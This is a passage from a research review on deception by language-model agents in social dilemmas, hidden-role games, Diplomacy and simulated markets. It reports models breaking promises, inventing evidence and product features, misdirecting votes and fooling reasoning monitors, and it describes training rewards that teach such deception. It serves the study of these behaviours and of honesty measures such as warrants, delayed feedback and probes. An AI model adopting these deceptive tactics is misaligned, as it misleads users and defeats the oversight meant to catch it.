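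False beliefs may not explain all of this. The agents could see who had harvested in earlier rounds, and some may have kept cleaning because two cleaners were needed to keep the waste from growing. Communication also slightly lowered the total in honest groups that mixed benevolent and neutral agents, because they cleaned too much and left apples unharvested. The deceptive agents were instructed to deceive, so the experiment measures how much agents can gain by deceiving others but doesn't test whether training would make them deceptive.

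In a harsher setting, communication protected a shared resource but did not make the agents peaceful. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 GPT-5 mini agents build industry and armies, attack their neighbours and draw on a common environment. Letting agents declare their next attack cut the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%, but attacks became slightly more frequent and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. Agents made some false declarations even without permission to lie. When they could see how truthful their neighbours had been, the extinction rate fell from 13% to zero.

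### How far private plans prove intent

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in 96.7% of cases. In nearly all of them, its private plan had already described both the false announcement and the real move, which shows that the model can produce a coherent plan to mislead and had not simply changed its mind. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of its broken announcements appeared in its plans, so there it mostly changed its move after hearing from the others.

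A written plan is still weak evidence of what caused the lie. The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The program then showed the plan again before the model made its announcement and final move, so the model may have followed the plan partly because it was in the prompt. Shi and colleagues describe the plans as self-reports that may not reflect the process inside the model. Shkolnikov's approach of varying the benefit would be more informative. If false announcements became rarer when no other agent could hear them, their effect on listeners would be part of the cause.

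Written reasoning can also fail to mention a lie. In the one-round games, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning in a majority of cases showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking a promise. This is not very surprising, since the models had been asked only for brief reasoning about promises they had not chosen. But a monitor searching for explicit plans to deceive would miss many broken promises.

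Tirapongprasert's team tested whether they could tell when the deceptive Gemma agent meant its promises to cooperate. A simple classifier trained on the agent's written reasoning did no better than chance, while one that used the network's internal activity separated sincere promises from insincere ones perfectly. However, only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, and the team recorded the activity as the model stated its move. The second classifier may therefore have detected the choice to defect, which an honest defector also makes, rather than an intention to deceive.

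## Training in games whose rules reward deceiving

Some games reward deception by design. In a hidden-role game, a small team knows everyone's role, while a larger team has to work out who its enemies are. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. In Avalon, players choose teams for missions, which hidden evil players can sabotage. In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks while an impostor tries to kill them, and reporting a body starts a discussion and a vote.

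If only winning counts, the hidden players have good reason to mislead the others. Villagers will vote out a werewolf who admits to being one, so the werewolf loses little by lying. The villagers can't ignore what everyone says, because they need each other's information. In a six-player game with two werewolves, two-thirds of the speakers are on the villagers' side. This resembles the coin example with c = 2/3, where believing the sender still beats guessing, so lying can persist.

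Learning to lie well is harder because a game may contain dozens of speeches and votes but has only one result, and a player can win despite a clumsy lie or lose despite a good one. Researchers have therefore tried different opponents, rewards and ways of giving credit for what a player says.

### A bonus for misleading others

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces Rescue the General, a game without words. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot him, and one green lumberjack harvests trees. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to, so blue players have to judge who is on their team by how everyone moves and shoots.

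The researchers gave the red soldier a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where

ρ = (chance that a red soldier would take this action) / (chance that a soldier of unknown team would take it)

If ρ is below 1, the action makes the soldier seem less likely to be red. Suppose an observer thinks a soldier has a 50% chance of being red, and that red soldiers would take an action 10% of the time and others 40% of the time. The observer then expects the action 25% of the time, so ρ is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The soldier gets a bonus of about 0.92, and the observer's suspicion falls to 20%. If the 10% and 40% are swapped, ρ is 1.6, the soldier gets a penalty of about 0.47, and suspicion rises to 80%.

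All the agents learned together, in four runs with the bonus and four without. At the end of training, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 with the bonus and 0.707 without it. A blue player who knew only the size of each team would give them a probability of 0.659. Deceptive red soldiers may therefore have left blue players worse informed than if they had seen nothing, although the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. The red soldier's score improved only from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 to 10.

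Without the bonus, red soldiers did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable than expected or too hard to discover. Surprisingly, the green player learned to disguise its role even without a bonus. The researchers suspect that red soldiers were posing as green, which made blue players hostile to anyone who looked green.

Hidden players may also win without much disguise if they can disable their opponents before those opponents identify them. In *Hidden Agenda*, a game by Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022), four crewmates collect fuel while an impostor tries to freeze them with a beam, and players communicate only through public votes. Five agents trained together for a billion steps, each always in the same role. In five of ten runs, the impostor came to dominate by freezing crewmates. In three, the crewmates learned to vote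 it out, and in the other two they usually finished refuelling first. These crewmates had extra training in predicting hidden roles. When crewmates lacked that training, the impostor won by freezing in all ten runs.

### Giving credit for a message

Language models can accuse, deny and invent evidence, so training them requires a way to determine which messages helped. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. After each message, the program added up the probabilities that each living crewmate would vote for the real impostor. A crewmate's reward for speaking was the change in this total.

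For example, if the probabilities that three crewmates assigned to the impostor rose from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after a message, the crewmate who sent it earned 0.6. The researchers reversed the sign for impostors, so an impostor earned reward by making the crewmates less sure of the truth.

Crewmates also practised naming the impostor from what they had seen and heard. With this practice and a reward for speaking, they won about twice as often as crewmates trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from better listening, and the reward for speaking added relatively little.

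The crewmates learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence, but sometimes invented it. Their reward depended on whether their messages moved listeners towards the right suspect, not on whether they were true. A reward for influence can therefore teach lying even to players whose side benefits from the truth. Impostors learned to copy the way crewmates spoke and to accuse others in return. The crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games after several rounds in which each side trained against earlier versions of the other.

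In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to play nine-player Werewolf using KTO, a method that needs only examples marked as good or bad, and they labelled individual moves and speeches. The models first imitated expert players, using data that included 331 annotated games, and then played against a varied pool of models. Werewolves got a good label for attacking villagers with special powers, and players who were voted out generally got a bad label for their speeches. GPT-4o also checked speeches against the facts of the game. A werewolf trained this way should get better at telling lies that keep it from being voted out and don't contradict anything the other players know.

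A model with 72 billion parameters won 12 of 20 games against experienced human players, including 7 of 10 as the werewolves. In tests with a smaller model, labelling each move separately gave an average win rate of 54.5%. When the researchers instead marked every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad, the rate was 45.8%. Training against varied opponents gave a win rate of 53.4%, compared with 48.3% for self-play.

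### Can winning alone teach deception?

Two studies from late 2026 disagree on whether a model can learn these games from wins and losses alone. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play one seat in each of six hidden-role games, with fixed models in the other seats. The model received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. Its average reward in Werewolf reached about 0.88 but then fell back to 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to only 0.39, and in most of the other games it changed little or fluctuated.

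Rewards for particular skills worked better. In One Night Werewolf, a player called the Minion knows who the werewolf is and is on the werewolf's side. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the Minion when the others voted for an innocent player it had chosen instead of the werewolf. The rate at which DeepSeek-7B drew votes to its target rose by 28.7%, and its side's win rate rose by 48%. For four other models, the vote rate rose by 2.1% to 11.8%. Training can therefore teach a model to misdirect a group, but the effect varies a lot between models.

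One Avalon role, the Assassin, did improve steadily when trained only on wins and losses. The Assassin's side can still win after losing the missions if the Assassin correctly guesses which good player is Merlin. Because the result depends heavily on this guess, it gives clear feedback on the Assassin's skill at identifying Merlin. The trained Assassin said very little during the game and concentrated on the guess.

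He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had much more success with wins and losses. Their model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning in one seat, with frozen copies of itself as teammates and the larger Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. Each update used 36 starting positions, played eight times each, and compared results only between games with the same start. The table shows win rates against Gemma-3-27B:

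| Stage | Three training games | Three unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The improvement in unfamiliar games was less reliable than it appears in the table. A repeat of the main run ended at 38.1% in those games, and ten runs of a lighter version averaged 45.8%. Still, every run improved in the training games, so rewarding only wins can teach a model hidden-role play under the right conditions. A competent starting model and many comparable games probably helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

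Separating the two sides shows what the model learned. The next table covers all six games:

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against unfamiliar Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against unfamiliar Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Majority players learned to share private information, check each other's claims and vote together, and this worked just as well against a new opponent. The hidden players' improvement disappeared against the new opponent. He et al. suggest that the hidden players had adapted their deception to the model they trained against. The majority's cooperation seems to have generalized better than the hidden players' deception, at least with a single training opponent.

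The hidden players also changed how they deceived. They accused players they knew to be innocent in 34% of speeches, up from 22% after imitation training, while statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. The other players can check a false claim against the game record but usually cannot disprove a suspicion.

High win rates are weak evidence of deception. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) compared 21 models over more than 8,700 games of Among Us and asked the players at fixed points what they believed. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its ability to detect impostors (r = 0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with how well it deceived others (r = 0.22), and somewhat more with how well it survived (r = 0.47). These models had no training on the game, but the result suggests that rewarding impostors for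 winning may teach them to survive by means other than deception.

### Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Players usually need help from others to advance, but no rule enforces their promises, so betraying a partner at the right moment can decide the game.

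Meta's Cicero (2022) reached human-level play in Diplomacy. Sarkar and colleagues explain that one part of the system used reinforcement learning to choose moves without dialogue, and another part wrote messages based on the intended moves. Reinforcement learning therefore did not directly shape what Cicero said, whereas it did shape what agents said in the hidden-role experiments.

Cicero's developers trained it to be honest, but Casey and colleagues note that Park and colleagues (2024) later showed it acting deceptively. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there. Basing messages on planned moves does not rule out this kind of deception, because a player can change its plan after making a promise or leave out what it has agreed with someone else.

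Punishment can make betrayal less attractive in Diplomacy, as it can in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that could agree on joint plans. Agents that broke their agreements gained an advantage over those that kept them, but most of this advantage disappeared when the other agents punished anyone who broke an agreement.

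### Persuasion in a simulated city

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden roles in a simulation of a simplified New York rather than a game. 150 Blue agents try to reach assigned destinations, while 100 Red agents try to talk them into passing billboards that earn advertising revenue. Agents do not know who is Red, so a Blue agent has to decide whose directions to trust. All the agents started as Qwen3-4B, and both sides trained with KTO over ten rounds.

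The share of Blue agents that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3% by the tenth round. The share that passed a billboard was lowest in the eighth round, at 70.7%. Blue agents rejected more than 90% of Red suggestions to go straight to a billboard before and after training, but most Blue agents still ended up at one. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to delayed or indirect influence.

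That explanation is uncertain because the measure counts every billboard visit, whether or not a Red agent caused it, and some Blue agents may have just got lost. The clearest improvement was that Blue agents became more willing to follow good advice from one another without becoming much easier to mislead directly. There is little evidence that Red agents became better deceivers, and their measured influence fell slightly in the rounds where Blue did better.

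### Does deception carry over to ordinary tasks?

A model that learns to deceive in Werewolf might deceive only in similar games, or it might become less honest in general. Ye and colleagues argue that bluffing in a game is fundamentally different from deception in the real world, but they did not test whether their training affected the model's behavior outside the game.

He's team made the only direct measurement in these training experiments. They tested their model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. GPT-6 Luna played the human and judged the answers in 290 conversations:

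| Stage | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 training steps | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 training steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

A partial lie here means concealing something or answering evasively. Reinforcement learning made outright falsehoods rarer and partial lies more common, but the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. If omissions count as deception, the total was 73.8% after imitation and 76.1% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. Counting only false statements would have made the model seem much more honest.

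The style of deception therefore seems to have carried over, but the amount did not clearly increase. In the games, too, the model moved away from claims that others could refute. However, these results come from a single model, tested mainly on one training run, and it had played both the hidden and the majority sides. The change could have come from learning to deceive, from learning to avoid being caught in a mistake, or from reinforcement learning in general. Training separate copies on the hidden side, the majority side and a game without deception would help distinguish these explanations.

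Other evidence is indirect. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that Aitchison's belief bonus cannot work outside games with fixed roles and visible actions, and gives this as a reason to rate the method low-risk. But this only limits where developers can use the bonus, and a language model could still carry habits from a game into other conversations.

Fine-tuning can affect honesty beyond the training examples. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that making just 1% of the fine-tuning data misaligned was enough to produce dishonest behaviour in other situations. The misaligned examples did not come from games, and training on ordinary bluffs may not have the same effect as training on harmful behaviour.

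Honesty can also carry over into a game. Casey and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B, trained with other researchers' method to prefer honest answers, as the informed agent in the death-room game. It deceived in only 6% of runs. When they instead adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, the rate was zero. So a model's behaviour in a game is at least partly connected to its behaviour elsewhere, but these results do not show that deception learned in a game carries over to other settings.

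### Are the models just playing a part?

Language models are trained on many stories and strategy guides in which werewolves lie, so a model's deception in Werewolf may come from imitating a familiar role and reveal little about how it would behave when doing real work. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) connects this objection to the "magic circle", a term from game studies for a space where the usual social rules do not apply.

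They designed a new hidden-role game to reduce the problem. Five players go on three missions, and before each one they secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without the cooperators identifying them. The same rules appear in ten settings, from a fantasy quest to a hospital where defectors covertly favour some patients. The researchers tested 12 models without training them. The table shows how often five of them chose to cooperate:

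| Model | Fantasy | Hospital | Policing | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 97% | 86% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 79% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 36% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 22% | 20% |

Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 defected more in the fantasy setting than in the hospital or police settings, as the objection predicts. Gemma did the reverse, and Gemini usually defected in every setting. A game-like story can therefore make a model more likely to deceive, but it does not explain all the deception.

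LieCraft only partly answers the objection. The role a model freely chooses is better evidence of its disposition than how it plays an assigned werewolf, and unfamiliar rules make memorised strategies less useful. But even in the hospital setting, the prompt contains the rules of the game and the players compete for points, so a model could treat the patients as part of a game. Olson and colleagues also avoided building a training system, to reduce the risk of producing better deceivers. Their results therefore show how much the setting matters before a model is trained on the game, but not whether training in one setting changes what a model does in another.

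## What competition for customers, votes and attention teaches

Markets, elections and social media can also reward deception, even though their rules don't require it as those of hidden-role games do. Sellers, candidates and influencers compete to be chosen by customers, voters and audiences, who often can judge them only by what they say.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, measured how much a seller can gain from an invented claim by asking four language models to choose between an honest product listing and the same listing with invented features added. Gemma 3 27B was the hardest to fool, but it still chose the padded listing 80% of the time when the listing had one invented feature. The other three models chose padded listings at least 95% of the time.

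Suppose two sellers offer the same product to a buyer like Gemma. If both are honest, each makes half the sales. If only one invents a feature, that seller makes 80% of them. If both do, each makes half again. Inventing a feature is therefore better for a seller whatever the rival does, as defecting is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But here the sellers do no worse when both invent features than when both are honest, and only the buyer is harmed.

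Checking can remove the dishonest seller's advantage. If the buyer has probability v of discovering the fabrication before paying, and then buys from the honest rival, the dishonest seller makes 0.8(1 − v) of the sales. This is less than half when v exceeds 37.5%.

A model can learn to invent features without being told to lie. Suppose 2% of its drafts contain an invented feature, buyers like Gemma compare the drafts in pairs, and the model then trains on the winners. About 3.2% of the winning drafts will contain an invented feature, so the model will learn to invent them more often.

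### Training on what an audience prefers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) applied this kind of training to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

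For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how often the trained models beat their untrained versions, where 50% would be a tie:

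| Task | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, winners only | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of problem. The next table gives the share of messages it flagged:

| Problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, winners only | Llama, text feedback |
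|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: unsupported numbers | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

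Most of the rates rose, but the paper's headline figures make the trade-off look clearer than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, figures that come from two different versions of Llama. The version trained only on winners gained 6.3 points in sales, and its misrepresentation rate rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the text-feedback version and amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, and in two of those gradings the trained and untrained models had the same rate. The election headline similarly combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in populism and unsupported numbers.

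Qwen's social media posts provide much stronger evidence. The share with unsupported numbers nearly tripled under text feedback, and all three gradings agreed closely. Selection alone can't explain this increase, because choosing between two drafts can at most double how common a trait is. Qwen may have learned a broader habit, such as quoting more figures. The measure counts any number missing from the source article, and such a number need not be false or persuasive. For example, one post by Qwen or Llama gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, a change unlikely to have won many extra likes.

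Two results don't fit the idea that false claims become more common because they win. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half when it trained on winning pitches, but its sales barely increased. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer unsupported numbers. It would help to know whether flagged messages won more often than unflagged ones, and whether training on randomly chosen drafts would change a model in the same way.

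El and Zou also repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but only 13 of the 20 problem rates rose, compared with 18 for the original audience. Misrepresentation and populist language rose in every case. Unsupported numbers in campaign statements did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement became slightly rarer.

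### Do instructions to stay truthful help?

El and Zou's prompts told the models to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts, but this instruction did not fully prevent the increases. Every version of the models had the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much larger the increases would have been without it.

Yang and colleagues did make that comparison, though without changing any model's weights. Four models acted as merchants and wrote listings for real products. They could see their rivals' listings but only some of each product's features, and the researchers measured what share of the features the merchants added were untrue. When the prompt told merchants to win at all costs and didn't mention honesty, the share was 82% to 99%. With six different honesty instructions, it ranged from 43% to 93%.

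The only wording that helped much was a warning that false claims would damage the merchant's reputation, and it worked mainly on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The amount of competition also had a large effect, with merchants inventing very little when their products differed from their rivals' and far more when the products were nearly identical.

### The Bidding Arena

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from competition by rewriting their own instructions. In their Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In one scenario, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but would charge $6,500, so neither can honestly meet both requirements.

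GPT-4o plays the client and reads only what the bidders say. Its prompt asks it to consider whether each bidder promised to meet the requirements, so a bidder who admits to a problem is at a disadvantage from the start. GPT-4o also acts as an auditor, which compares the bidders' statements with their true abilities. After a session, one of the bidders learns the result, reflects on it and revises its strategy. The table shows the results for six models whose prompts did not mention deception:

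| Model | Win rate, before → after | Sessions with deception, before → after | False claims per session, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |

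Ying and colleagues' agents were already deceiving in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything, although the paper concludes that deception emerged spontaneously as the agents evolved. Revision made them win about six times as often on average but increased their false claims by only about 10%. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause, such as more persuasive writing or better-chosen lies.

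The win rates before revision are puzzling because those of the two opposing bidders add up to 12% at most, although the client is prompted to name a winner. In the study's longer debates, the two rates add up to 100%. The pre-revision figures match a test in which each bidder spoke once, whereas the agents that revised their strategies played five-round sessions. Part of the increase after revision may therefore come from the change in format.

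The paper also calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. In evolutionary game theory, this means that a few individuals who behave differently cannot spread through a population that uses the strategy. If E(X, Y) is the payoff to X when it meets Y, deception is stable against honesty when

E(deceive, deceive) > E(honest, deceive)

or when these two are equal and E(deceive, honest) > E(honest, honest). In the example of the two sellers, inventing features passes this test, because 0.5 is greater than 0.2. The Bidding Arena did not measure these payoffs. Only one bidder revised its strategy, it did so only once, and hardly any bidder was honest to begin with.

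Ying and colleagues steered some agents towards honesty, in ten scenarios with three of the models. Their prompt warned that being caught lying would ruin the agent's reputation, although nothing in the arena could catch a liar. These agents often won, and Gemini won every time. But the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 from agents that had revised their strategies without such guidance. The false claims were concentrated in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but the auditor was counting falsehoods, so these agents were not competing honestly.

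This also weakens the claim that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every contest with the revised strategies they had developed when encouraged to deceive. Qwen won two-thirds with its "honest" strategy, while agents that had not revised their strategies won only 11% to 22%.

### Simulated audiences and real people

Both sets of experiments use language models as judges, and a message that persuades GPT-4o-mini may not persuade a person. El and Zou tested this for Llama's sales pitches, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. In the Bidding Arena, human experts agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner in 96% of the 50 sessions they read.

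But the people in these tests also had only words to go on. They spent no money, received no product and could not ask for references. The tests therefore suggest that models can stand in for people who cannot check a claim. They provide little evidence about customers who return faulty goods, and none about whether the false claims made people choose a pitch. The simulated audiences also never learn to distrust a seller, much like the frozen partners that a small Qwen model learned to mislead.

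*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on political conversations between language models and 76,977 people in Britain. The models had no rival speakers, but the researchers optimised some of them for persuasion. At each turn, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the program sent that reply. For the Llama models, this method moved opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

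The false claims may not have been what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg's team told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the errors seem to have been a by-product of this. If so, the errors don't count as deception in the functional sense, although they still misinformed people. Fine-tuning on successful conversations, the closest method to El and Zou's, made the models more accurate, with no clear gain in persuasion.

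Companies already train models on the reactions of real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a model to write ads, using data on how earlier ads had performed. In a large trial on Facebook, the model significantly increased the click rate. Click rates do not measure whether the ads also became less truthful.

### Making lies expensive

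Platforms use ratings to discourage dishonest sellers, but ratings deter less near the end of a seller's career. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. The platform fixed the prices, so sellers could not undercut one another or collude on price. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality product described honestly, $1 on a low-quality product described honestly, and $6 on a low-quality product described as high-quality. With ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it.

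The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a warrant. A seller staked $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a share c of false claims, a seller who lies under warrant earns an average of 6 − 8c dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once c exceeds a quarter. Misdescribed sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

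Warrants helped much less when messages about a price war put pressure on sellers. Sellers then made 8.0 misdescribed sales per run with warrants, compared with 9.8 with ratings alone. But Lei and colleagues note that Mehta and colleagues (2025) also found less cheating with warrants when language models sold to human buyers, so the benefit doesn't depend on simulated customers.

A warrant works only if somebody can establish the truth. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that see only complaints. If D is the rate of complaints about a seller and r is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, the reputation falls by

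c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

τ is set slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints that even honest sellers receive, so honest sellers lose nothing. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully, and c sets the penalty's overall strength. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales, whereas they kept 91% of them under a strong penalty with no allowance for mistaken complaints.

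The penalty reduced dishonest merchants' sales but barely changed what they wrote. The merchants became more honest only when the program followed each fall in reputation with a note asking them to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Yang and colleagues attribute this to self-interest. The note's wording may also matter, because a version that appeared in every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty.

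### Training for honesty

A model that trains on its results should not need such a note, because a penalty would lower its reward directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a similar idea by changing when the judge chose between responses. They trained small Llama models as shopping assistants that could see each product's true features, which the customer could not. A larger Llama model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the purchase met its needs.

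With immediate verdicts, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. With delayed verdicts, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on delayed verdicts |
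|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

No rival seller took part in this experiment, so a model can learn to mislead without competing against other agents if its judge has to decide before it can know the truth. The effect of delayed verdicts also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a test of hallucination, the original model scored 0.44, the model trained on delayed verdicts 0.50, and the one trained on immediate verdicts 0.43.

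Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded honesty itself in the dialogue where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to keep the buyer's beliefs close to the truth throughout the conversation. After this training, belief misalignment was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for the model they started from and 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% is relative to the instruction-tuned version.

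The honest seller also earned a lower average task reward, 0.40 compared with 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version. Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant sacrifice, and results varied widely between dialogues. But a company might hesitate to give up a quarter of its reward if its competitors kept the less honest model. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues lowered misalignment to 0.25 and kept the reward almost unchanged, at 0.52. Telling models to be truthful was unreliable. With that instruction, a Gemma model had a misalignment of 0.33, and a much larger Llama model had 0.75.

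## How agents form coalitions, and against whom

Agents can be loyal to one another while misleading somebody else. In Diplomacy, for instance, Cicero made a false promise to England to further a plan it had made with Germany. Knowing that some agents in a group of three or more cooperate is therefore not enough, because they may be cooperating against the rest.

### Two against one

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can win 12 points if any two of them agree how to divide the points, leaving the third with nothing. If A and B agree to take 6 each, C can offer A 7 and keep 5, which is better for both A and C. B now has nothing and can offer C 6. No division is safe from such offers, because the two agents with the smallest shares have at most 8 points between them and can gain by dropping the third agent and dividing all 12.

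Loyalty can still benefit agents if the game repeats. Two agents that always split the prize evenly get 6 points each per round, while each agent would average only 4 if every pair were equally likely to form. If A and B are allies, A can cooperate with B by deceiving C. When A pretends to accept C's offer, C has no reason to approach B, and the alliance survives another round.

An agent's bargaining power in such games depends on how many winning teams it could complete. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. A government needs 50 seats, so any two parties can form one, and the smallest party has as much power as the other two. This power can be measured by the Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair share. If the parties join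 a government one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival gives the government the seats it needs. The second party to arrive always does this, and each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3.

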